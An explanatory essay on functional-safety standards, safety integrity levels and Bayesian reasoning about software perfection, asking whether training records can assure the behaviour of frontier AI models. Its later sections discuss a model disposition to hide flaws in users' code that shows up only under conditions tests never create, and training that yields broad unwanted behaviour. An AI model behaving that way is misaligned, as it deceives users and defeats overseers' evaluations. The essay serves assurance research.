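# Development Process Rigour as Evidence About the Behaviour of Trained AI Models

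## The argument from process in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the controller that stops a train or the system that shuts down a reactor. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in the late 1990s and revised in 2010. The *IEC61508 Guide* distinguishes two kinds of requirement that engineers write when they apply the standard. A safety function requirement specifies what the equipment must do, such as stop the blade if the guard is open, and a safety integrity requirement specifies how likely the equipment must be to do it.

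For the most demanding uses, no developer can run a program long enough before release to show that it fails rarely enough to meet the integrity requirement. Functional safety instead infers that design mistakes in a program are probably rare if competent people built it by a rigorous process and recorded what they did at each step. Records of how people made and checked a product are process evidence, while tests, analyses and operating experience of the finished product are product evidence.

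Companies that train frontier models, the most capable current AI systems, also keep records of their data, training runs and evaluations. Whether those records support a similar inference about how a trained model behaves depends on the assumptions behind that inference, which are easiest to see in ordinary software.

### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 sorts every failure of a safety-related system into one of two classes. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions from the 2010 edition. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as a worn relay contact or a cracked solder joint. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large batch of relays fails at a steady rate. Engineers can estimate that rate before the product goes on sale, using statistical methods, operating experience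 and industry databases (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*).

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove. Replacing the failed unit does not fix the problem, because the new one has the same flaw. This flaw, called a systematic fault, causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. The standard's examples of causes are human errors in specifying requirements, designing or installing hardware, and writing software. Software does not wear out, so all software failures are systematic.

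It might seem to follow that a program has no failure rate at all. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, grant that a program is simply correct or incorrect against its specification. But the outside world feeds it inputs in an unpredictable sequence, so a fault that only a rare input triggers will produce failures at irregular intervals, much as wear does. If each input has a small probability *p* of provoking a failure, and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, then the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

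1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−*Kpt*).

The failure rate therefore exists, but it is hard to learn in advance. A new program has no operating history. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the safety margins used in other engineering do not carry over either, because software lacks the continuity they depend on. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles ten messages a second may still fail on nine that arrive in a different order.

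### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function to one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target for dangerous failures. The target is a rate per hour for functions that work continuously, and a probability of failing when needed for functions that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. Habli and colleagues reproduce the target ranges for each level.

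| Level | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | On demand: probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The strict end of SIL 4 allows one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Civil aviation uses the same figure for its most critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini show that it is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

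The level also determines how rigorously the developer must work. For each stage of development, the standard lists techniques and marks them as recommended (R) or highly recommended (HR) at each level. According to a draft of the software part (IEC, 1997), a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should write down the reason and agree on it with the assessor. The rows below are from the 2010 edition, as copied in *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, a brochure from Parasoft, which makes testing tools.

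| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that execute every statement of the code | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests in which each condition independently changes a decision (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |
| Links from system safety requirements forward to software safety requirements | R | R | HR | HR |
| Static analysis of data flow | R | HR | HR | HR |

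Other requirements also become stricter as the SIL rises. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors and developers, sets evidence that rests on judgement, such as field trials, as the minimum for SIL 1 and 2. It calls for objective acceptance criteria at SIL 3, where they are available, and for the highest rigour available at SIL 4, which may mean formal proof. Formal methods, in which engineers state requirements in mathematical notation, become highly recommended for the requirements specification at SIL 4. Assessors must also be more independent at higher levels. A separate person may assess SIL 1 software, but SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. At the levels between, a novel or complex design is a reason to choose the more independent assessor.

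Some checks apply at every level. Assessors look for a configuration management system that holds the requirements, source code, test plans, test results and development tools, and lets the developer rebuild any earlier version. They also closely examine any tool whose output ends up in the product, usually a compiler, which translates source code into the instructions a processor runs.

### What testing can show

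Developers would need little of this apparatus if they could measure a program's failure rate by testing it. According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ failures an hour. SIL 4 requires a rate at least four orders of magnitude below that range, and even SIL 1, in continuous operation, requires a rate a factor of ten below it.

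Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to close the gap. In their example, a system may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers test *n* copies and wait for *r* failures, the expected duration is the mean time to failure multiplied by *r*/*n*. Waiting for one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand. Habli and colleagues quote the 114,155-year figure for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is correct for a single copy because that test would also take a billion hours. All these durations are optimistic, because a single observed failure gives a very poor estimate of a rate and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

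A long run without any failure is the best news a test can bring, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated what it is worth. For an observer with no prior opinion about the program, the probability that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures, but only about a one in a million chance that the next billion will be. An observer can reach a higher probability only by starting with a favourable opinion of the system. In another example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million-hour figure from the outset, and needs grounds for that belief that the test cannot provide.

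Removing bugs found in testing improves reliability less than one might hope, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs. They estimated that one program would reach the target only after 23 bugs were removed, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

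Faster computers have shifted the limits somewhat. Returning to the subject two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation on emulators. The weak point then becomes the test equipment, because the simulated inputs may not resemble real ones and the oracle, the mechanism that judges each output right or wrong, may not be trustworthy at such rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when developers validate software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

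### From a failure rate to a record of work

Habli and colleagues describe how, under these standards, a developer who cannot show that software meets its target failure rate shows instead that its development complied with the process for the relevant level. The claim then changes from meeting the target to everyone concerned having sufficient confidence in the safety function. DO-178B, an aviation software standard, states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that chipmakers following IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart, ISO 26262, also manage systematic failures through rigorous development and leave them out of the calculated hardware failure figures. A chip's quoted failure rate can therefore be accurate even though it excludes failures caused by design mistakes.

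The new claim is about assurance rather than failure rate. A failure rate measures how often the product goes wrong, while assurance is justified confidence in a claim about the product, so it depends on what people know. A program may be flawless even if nobody has grounds to believe it is, and a poor program may have impressive paperwork.

Good practice is also only indirect evidence about the failure rate. Reviews and proofs aim to prevent or find faults, so a record of good reviews is evidence that the program has no faults, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011. The record is not evidence that any remaining faults will cause a failure less than once in a hundred million hours. Whether stricter levels produce safer software is disputed. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, regards the reasoning as circular, because developers turn to a recommended process when nobody can measure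 the failure rate, and then face the problem of measuring whether the process succeeded.

### The four premises

For process records to justify a belief that dangerous design faults are rare, four things have to be true.

- **Traceability:** the failures of concern come from mistakes at steps the process controls.
- **Detection:** the prescribed checks prevent or find most of those mistakes.
- **Repeatability:** the same process yields products alike in the properties that matter.
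- **Fidelity:** the process carried out was the one documented.

An invented example shows what each step does. A company builds a braking controller for driverless warehouse trucks. In a hazard analysis, its engineers find that a moving truck could hit someone if it loses its speed signal. They write requirement B-12: when the speed signal is invalid, the controller shall command full braking within 100 milliseconds. The designer decides that the software will read the sensor every 10 milliseconds and command the brakes after five invalid readings in a row. A programmer writes the code and labels it B-12. A colleague checks the code against the design. Unit tests feed the code four, five and six invalid readings in a row to check it below, at and above the threshold. Finally, a technician unplugs the sensor on a real controller and finds that the brake command comes 63 milliseconds later.

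Under the IEC's 1997 draft, the record of such a validation should contain the version of the plan, the safety function tested, the equipment used with its calibration data, the result, and any discrepancy between expected and actual results. An assessor can trace that record back through code, design and requirement to the hazard, or trace the hazard forward to the record.

Now suppose that a loose connector lets through one good reading after every four bad ones. The counter resets each time and never reaches five, so the truck keeps moving. Every truck of this design will do the same whenever its connector comes loose in this way. The loose connector is physical damage, but the design's failure to handle it is a systematic fault. The traceability premise holds here because an investigator can trace the fault to a specific step, the designer's decision to count only consecutive bad readings.

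Detection is less certain. The code does what the design prescribes, so a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong, and the unit tests will pass. Reviewers will find the mistake only if they check the design against the requirement and think of an intermittent signal. This is why the draft standard has developers verify the output of each phase against the phase before, starting with the requirements, rather than relying only on a test at the end.

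The company relies on repeatability when it argues that its earlier controllers have worked well and that it built this one the same way. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a statistical argument in which the new product is one more member of a population. The argument can fail because the sample is small or because the new product differs from the old ones in an important way. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products or between the processes that produce them. Even if we grant the similarity, a short history supports only a modest conclusion. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten good controllers out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

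The fidelity premise, the most mundane of the four, is that the file describes work actually done on the product in the truck. It fails if the reviewer signed the form without reading the code, or if the technician tested version 2.3 but the factory loaded version 2.4. In either case, the other three premises cannot support a conclusion about that product.

### How developers make a frontier model

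A large language model is a neural network, a fixed arithmetical structure with very many adjustable values called weights. Engineers write the code for the structure and the training, but they do not write the weights, which training sets.

In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A loss function turns the error into a number. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight *w*, loss *L* and step size η, the simplest form of the rule is

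*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*.

The computers repeat this step a great many times on fresh batches of text, starting from random weights.

Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that the model learns to respond like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) gives each attempt a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The training recipe consists of the data, objectives, settings and order of stages.

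During and after training, developers measure the model's abilities, check for dangerous knowledge and unwanted behaviour, and have testers try to provoke failures. At release they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model, outlines its training and reports the evaluation results.

### The question for trained models

Much of the process used for the warehouse truck has a counterpart in training a model. A developer can require in writing that the model must not deceive its users, put examples of honesty into the fine-tuning data, reward honest answers, and file the scores from an evaluation of deception. The chain breaks in the middle. Where the truck had a few lines of code labelled B-12, the model has only its weights, which no reviewer can check against a design because none exists.

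In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare AI with the engineering of systems such as flight controls. They divide the traditional process into eight steps, from a description of the environment, through hazard analysis and safety requirements, to a specification, a verified implementation and a final assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe. Confidence in the implementation generally depends on a strong understanding of how it works, which is seldom available for learned behaviour. Assessors therefore have to rely on testing from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to provide very low confidence. The earlier steps are also harder, because a general-purpose model has no single environment in which to look for hazards.

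A developer could follow the rules for software tools conscientiously and still not establish how the trained model will behave. Training software resembles a compiler in that its output goes straight into the product, and a developer could validate it thoroughly and prove that it calculates every gradient correctly. But a compiler translates a program that already prescribes the behaviour, so an assessor can check the translation against that program. Gradient descent works from examples and rewards, and many different sets of weights could score equally well on them yet behave differently in situations the training never covered.

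Functional safety engineers developed the argument from process for products whose behaviour people had specified and written down before a machine carried it out. No one writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so the argument's four premises may not all hold for it.

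## How well the argument holds for conventional software

The argument from process is strongest for conventional software. Even there, safety engineers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether a stricter process produces safer software, and about how much an assessor can learn about a particular program from a record of that process.

### Stricter levels and fewer defects

DO-178B assigns no failure rate to its software levels, and in a passage that Habli and colleagues quote, it says that engineers assessing a whole aircraft system cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. Railway standards are more ambiguous because they treat the rate of systematic failures as unquantifiable but list integrity levels beside tolerable failure rates in the same table. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, observes that railway engineers have implicitly come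 to expect dangerous design failures in a SIL 4 system to occur at roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ an hour.

The consultant Felix Redmill warned against that expectation early on, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000). He argued that the techniques listed for each safety integrity level (SIL) reflect value judgements about what a developer ought to do, and that a developer who follows them carefully may still miss the target. He also described a fallacy that Hamilton and Rees had identified, in which developers reason that because the requirement was for a SIL 3 system and they followed the SIL 3 process, they have built a SIL 3 system. The valid conclusion is only that the developers followed the process, produced the evidence appropriate to SIL 3, and had an assessment confirm this. Redmill accepted that such evidence increases confidence in the software, though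 it is usually too weak to show that the software meets its target.

He also points out that an integrity level does not indicate which properties matter in a given application. In one incident he describes, an air traffic control system crashed during routine testing after a momentary power loss. Restarting it took about an hour, during which the radar and back-up systems were also down. Controllers needed a system that recovered quickly, but a developer can work to a high integrity level without making quick recovery a goal.

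In 2001 McDermid looked for evidence that risk varies with level. He concluded, as quoted by Habli and colleagues, that "the evidence does not support the assumptions" that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. He called the assumption questionable at the least, but acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. Ladkin wrote in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) that no one had demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development process and the quality of the product. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), he wrote that no one had reliably demonstrated a causal connection either, and suggested this was because quality depends on how well people do the work as well as on which steps they carry out.

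A regulator who prescribes a process to make software safer needs the process to cause the improvement, but an assessor who only uses the development record as evidence could rely on a correlation, provided the new program came from the same kind of developers and the same kind of problem as the programs in which the correlation was found.

Measured comparisons between levels are rare, and the best known has a serious flaw. In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, a set of conference slides, Thomas (2003) argued that the industry should abandon SILs. He relied partly on German and Mooney (2001), who reported on static analysis (examining code without running it) of avionics programs assigned to Levels A and B of DO-178B. Level A covers software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and it requires MC/DC tests that Level B does not. The analysts found between one defect in 6 lines and one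 in 60 for programs written in C, and one in 250 for SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada that lets tools prove properties of a program. They judged that about 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. They found no significant difference between Levels A and B, and Thomas concluded that the practices for Level A had not affected defect rates.

In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) disputes that conclusion. He led one of the teams that analysed the code for the C-130J transport aircraft in about 1996. He recalls that most of the code had not yet gone through DO-178B verification when the analysts saw it. They recorded about seven categories of anomaly, ranging from defects that could cause a catastrophic failure to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels examined the worst C program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand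 lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the coding to a single contractor. The certification engineer rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement. Thomas wrote in the same exchange that the published account had misled him.

Daniels was writing from memory more than twenty years later. If he is right about the timing, the analysts measured the code before the additional Level A checks could remove defects, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about Level A. The worst program is even modest evidence in favour of process, because an assessor caught it before it flew. Daniels accepts that the data show differences between methods of writing code. The one SPARK program had fewer defects than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program, and automatically generated code had fewer than handwritten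 code.

Other figures also suggest that particular methods make a difference. Ladkin collected several in his 2005 article.

| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Good practice in the early 2000s | under 1 |
| C code written under Les Hatton's strict "Safer C" procedures | about 0.24 |
| SHOLIS, a system that advises on helicopter landings on ships (27,000 lines, 1997) | 0.22 |
| Mondex, a smart card security project (100,000 lines, 1999) | 0.04 |

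Praxis, a company that specialised in mathematically rigorous development, built both SHOLIS and Mondex. The best defect figure is about one twenty-fifth of the upper limit for good practice. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Hatton counted only executable lines while Praxis also counted comments. Companies with poor results also have little reason to publish them. A defect count cannot be converted directly into a failure rate, because some faults cause a failure once an hour and others once in thousands of years.

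Thomas agreed that stronger methods can reduce defects and added that they often save money, which is why he objected to reserving them for the higher levels. The evidence therefore favours specific techniques over levels as a whole. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) makes a similar distinction. Some techniques, such as sound static analysis, can eliminate entire classes of fault. But engineers usually know very little about how much a technique improves reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much it contributed to a particular system.

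### The operating record

People care about whether software fails dangerously in service, and defect counts are only a proxy for that. The record on dangerous failures is much more encouraging. Habli and colleagues cite a 1996 analysis by Martin Shooman that suggests failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour for avionics software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. That does not reach the 10⁻⁹ target, but it is at least a thousand times lower than the rate that testing before release can usually demonstrate.

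Littlewood and Rushby also cite the flight control systems of the Airbus fleets, which use diverse channels. These are separately designed versions of the same function, so a mistake in one need not disable the other. After very extensive use in service, the systems had apparently suffered no critical failure where Airbus had used diversity. The exception they discuss involved software that had no diverse backup. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because this software used a poor algorithm for discarding spikes in the data on the wing's angle to the airflow. Like the warehouse truck whose counter reset on every good reading, the A330 had a design that mishandled an intermittent signal, and the mistake reached airline service.

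The most explicit attempt to check a safety integrity level (SIL) against experience comes from railways. Short examined whether SIL 4 signalling equipment achieves the failure rate that engineers associate with that level. He used manufacturers' data sheets and published deployment figures to estimate a total of 7.1 × 10⁸ hours of operation. Four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from authorising conflicting train movements, accounted for 4.1 × 10⁸ hours, and onboard units of the European train control system for 3 × 10⁸. Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such equipment, but he cautiously assumed that one had occurred, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour.

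This allowance is less cautious than it looks. If the true rate were 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, the chance of seeing no accident in that many hours would be about 37 per cent. At three times that rate, the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

However, the target is for unsafe failures, most of which do not end in an accident. Short therefore used trains passing a signal at danger as a similar event with better records. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, about 500 potentially dangerous cases occurred for each one that led to an accident. Assuming a ratio of between 100 and 1,000 for signalling failures, he inferred an unsafe failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is the SIL 2 range. Short attributes much of the shortfall to missing data about equipment in service. With plausible guesses for the missing data, the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁸ an hour, on the edge of the SIL 4 range, but he describes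 this figure as conjecture.

These records make it hard to argue that rigorous development achieves nothing, but they are weaker evidence of what the process itself contributed. Short studied only SIL 4 equipment, so he had no less rigorously developed systems to compare it with. Some of the interlockings he studied also predate the standards. He justifies including them by arguing that the standards codified what good engineers were already doing. Experienced suppliers, simple functions and corrections made in service may explain the low failure rate as much as the documented development process does.

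### Process evidence as backing

Habli and colleagues describe the difficulty as a "large inductive gap". An argument is inductive when its premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Here, the argument goes from confidence that the developer used good tools and methods to a claim that the software performs a safety function with a certain failure rate. Standards don't state the reasoning that connects the two.

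Habli and colleagues propose a smaller but better defined role for process evidence. The developer first makes an argument about the product, in which each test or analysis supports a specific claim about a safety function. Process records then give reasons to trust those tests and analyses. In their example, two separately designed software components must each prevent a missile from launching too early. The developer supports the claim for one component with tests and a mathematical analysis of the states it can enter. An assessor who reads "all tests passed" can use process records to check whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether the test cases covered every safety requirement, and whether the tests ran on the final code and the intended hardware.

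In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly distinguish primary evidence, which directly supports a safety claim, from backing, which is evidence that the primary evidence is trustworthy. They work out what backing is necessary by asking how each input to a test might go wrong. For example, if someone defines the expected output incorrectly, the software can pass every test and still lack the required function.

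Ladkin's 2011 paper illustrates why backing matters even for a mathematical proof. Suppose a developer uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to show that a design satisfies its requirements, and that a summer intern did the work to learn the tool. The intern may have misunderstood the requirements, misread the prover's output, or worked from a different design from the one in the product. An assessor has to know who did the work and how others checked it, because reading the proof's conclusion cannot rule out these errors.

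Backing can support good product evidence, but it cannot replace missing evidence. In the warehouse truck example, the calibration record and software version support the result of the test with the unplugged sensor, but no number of such records would make that test cover a loose connector. Habli and colleagues say that if a software engineer can tell the engineers responsible for the whole system only that a prescribed process was followed, this has little relevance to whether the system is safe.

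### Combining confidence in the process with tests

Process evidence can also serve more directly as grounds for believing that a program has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a program "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs, though it may still have faults that do not matter for safety.

Any given program either is perfect or is not, so Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting the probability of perfection by imagining all the programs that might have resulted from a particular problem and a particular way of developing and checking software. The actual program is a random draw from this collection, and the probability of perfection is the share of perfect programs in it. Reviews, proofs and competent staff affect that share, so knowing about the process helps to estimate it.

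Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) observe in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people rarely combine reasoning about correctness with reasoning about the probability of failure. Strigini and Povyakalo do so using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A simple version of the calculation shows how much each kind of evidence contributes.

Call the probability of perfection, judged from the process, θ (theta). If the program is faulty, let *q* be the probability that it fails on a demand, meaning one occasion when it has to act. Testers now present *n* demands, chosen independently and in the proportions expected in real use, and the program passes them all. A perfect program was certain to do so. A faulty one had probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is faulty after passing is

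(1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

Multiplying by *q* gives the expected probability of failure on the next demand:

(1 − θ)*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The assessor does not know *q*. Experts can often state only part of what a full calculation would require, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study the case of an expert who makes one claim about the probability of failure and gives a level of confidence in it. A conservative assessor uses what the expert believes and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else, which here means choosing the *q* that makes the expression largest. Spreading belief over several values of *q* cannot make the expression any larger, because a ratio of two weighted sums never exceeds the largest of the individual ratios.

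The expression does have a maximum between the extremes. If *q* is large, the faulty program would probably have failed during testing, and if *q* is tiny, the fault does little harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst value of *q*, which satisfies

(*n* + 1)*q* − 1 = [(1 − θ)/θ](1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺¹,

and at that value the expected probability of failure is [(*n* + 1)*q* − 1]/*n*.

For 1,000 successful demands and θ = 0.9, the worst value of *q* is about 0.00104, or one failure in 960 demands. A program with that failure rate has a 35 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Passing them raises the probability of perfection from 90 to about 96.2 per cent. Multiplying the remaining 3.8 per cent by 0.00104 gives a bound of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives this bound for other values of θ, and the approximate number of successful demands needed to lower it to 10⁻⁴, where SIL 4 begins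 for functions that act on demand.

| θ, the probability of perfection | Worst-case failure probability after 1,000 successes | Successes needed for 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 390 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 44,000 |
| 0 | no bound | no number suffices |

Neither kind of evidence supports a strong claim by itself under these pessimistic rules. Before any testing, an assessor with θ = 0.9 can claim only that the failure probability is at most 0.1, since the program might be faulty and fail every time. The 1,000 successful tests lower that bound by a factor of about 2,500. With θ = 0, the formula reduces to *q*, which can be anything up to 1, because the pessimistic calculation has to allow for someone who was certain from the start that the program had one particular failure probability and so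 would learn nothing from the tests. In practice an assessor would have some further opinion about *q*. An observer with no prior opinion, who treats every failure probability as equally likely, arrives at 1/(*n* + 2), or about 10⁻³ after 1,000 successes. The pessimistic calculation with 90 per cent confidence in perfection gives a figure about 25 times lower.

The advantage grows over long periods of operation. For the observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about a one in a million chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor with θ = 0.9 can put the chance of surviving any period at 90 per cent or more, because a perfect program never fails. That is comparable to what the aviation target implies for one critical system over the working life of a large fleet. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues give this lifetime freedom from failure as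 one reason to estimate the probability of perfection. However, the assessor still allows up to a 10 per cent chance that the program is faulty, in which case every aircraft carries the same fault and it may cause failures often.

Littlewood and Rushby had another use in mind. In the early 1990s, one of them helped assess the system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system had two channels, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much software was correct, so the requirement was a failure probability no worse than 10⁻³ per demand. The second channel used fixed wiring and was simple enough that its designers might have claimed it was perfect.

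A demand that is difficult for one of two such channels is often difficult for the other, so engineers cannot simply multiply the channels' failure probabilities. They can instead multiply the probability that the complex channel fails, *p*A, by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, *p*B. Whether the simple channel is perfect was settled when it was built and does not depend on the demand. Once *p*A and *p*B are known, a failure of the complex channel on one demand therefore does not change the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Even if an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does, the probability that both fail is at most *p*A × *p*B.

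Assessors do not know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and a single misunderstanding of the requirements could cause faults in both channels. In an example that allows for this, Ladkin takes 10⁻³ for each channel and 10⁻⁵ for a shared mistake, the lowest figure that British nuclear practice allows anyone to claim. The total is about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake.

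All of these results depend on where θ comes from, and small programs have a large advantage here. Suppose that faults occur independently, with an average of *d* per thousand lines. A program of *L* thousand lines then has no faults with probability e^(−*dL*). At the Mondex rate of 0.04, that probability is 96 per cent for a thousand lines and 2 per cent for a hundred thousand. At one fault per thousand lines, a thousand-line program has a 37 per cent chance of having none. These figures underestimate the probability of perfection, since most faults are not dangerous, but they may help explain why assessors take the claim seriously only for very simple software.

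Expert judgement does not settle the matter either. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an exercise in which twelve experts assessed how likely one system was to have various failure rates. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The averages of the other nine still appeared to spread over two or three orders of magnitude, even after the experts had discussed the system and revised their estimates. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the bound by a factor of about 75, yet an assessor cannot tell from the research on levels which of those values a good SIL 3 file justifies. Bayes' rule shows what follows from a given degree of confidence in the process, but the inductive gap that Habli and colleagues identified remains in the choice of θ.

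The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble use. Ladkin sets out what this requires when an assessor relies on a history of operation. To be 99 per cent confident that software will run for 100,000 hours without failure, the assessor needs nearly 500,000 hours of failure-free operation. During that time the software version must stay the same, the inputs must arrive with the same frequencies as in the intended use, and the checks on the outputs must catch every failure. Because small changes can have large effects in software, even slightly relaxing these conditions can undermine the conclusion.

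### Software that has already failed

A single observed failure reduces θ to zero under Bayes' rule, whether the assessor began at 0.5 or at 0.9999, because a perfect program cannot fail. The developer of a braking controller can then find the fault, correct it and argue afresh that the new version is perfect. Someone has usually seen a large language model fail before the assessment begins, if only by inventing a fact or mishandling an instruction. An assessor who counts every such error as a fault therefore starts in the bottom row of the table, where no number of successful tests produces a bound.

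To be useful, θ must concern a narrower claim, such as the absence of one specific disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions). For example, θ could be the probability that a model has no disposition to hide flaws in the code it writes for users. The model's invented facts do not refute that claim, so θ can be above zero. If an assessor has good grounds for setting θ at 0.9, and the model writes clean code in 1,000 independent tests that would give the disposition a fair chance to appear, the bound is again 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

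However, the grounds have to concern that disposition. A record of careful training does not justify 0.9 unless something in the training bears on hidden flaws in code, although a developer might also draw on experience with earlier models. The assessor should also settle on the exact claim before looking at the results. Otherwise, anyone could keep θ high indefinitely by redefining the disposition to exclude each new failure.

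High confidence in each of many narrow claims can also leave much lower confidence that all of them are true. If an assessor considers 50 dangerous dispositions separately and is 99 per cent confident that each is absent, confidence that all 50 are absent could be as low as 50 per cent (1 − 50 × 0.01), because the doubts may add together. This figure doesn't cover dispositions that nobody thought to list.

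It is especially important here that tests resemble use, because a disposition may depend on conditions that the testers never create. Suppose that 1 per cent of real use involves such conditions, and that a model with the disposition always hides a flaw under those conditions and never otherwise. If none of the 1,000 tests creates them, the model will pass every test, just as a model without the disposition would, so the results give no reason to revise θ. At θ = 0.9, the expected probability of a hidden flaw is 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³, about 25 times the bound the assessor calculated from the same 1,000 successes.

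## Whether unwanted model behaviour comes from mistakes in the process

To judge from training records whether a model has a dangerous disposition, an assessor needs to know which mistakes in training would produce one. An investigator could trace the warehouse truck's failure to the single decision to count only consecutive bad readings. The traceability premise holds for trained models only if their dangerous behaviour also comes from mistakes at steps the developer controls. Some of it clearly does, but since 2025 several groups of researchers have trained models on data with a narrow flaw, or with no flaw a reviewer would recognise, and found broad changes in behaviour that none of the training examples displayed.

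### Faults, insufficiencies and unwanted generalisations

Suppose the truck company adds a camera and trains a neural network to recognise people. A script that prepares the training photographs wrongly labels a batch of pictures of people "empty aisle", and the network overlooks some people as a result. This is a familiar kind of systematic fault. The script violated the company's requirement that labels be correct, and an investigator can find the line of the script that caused the fault.

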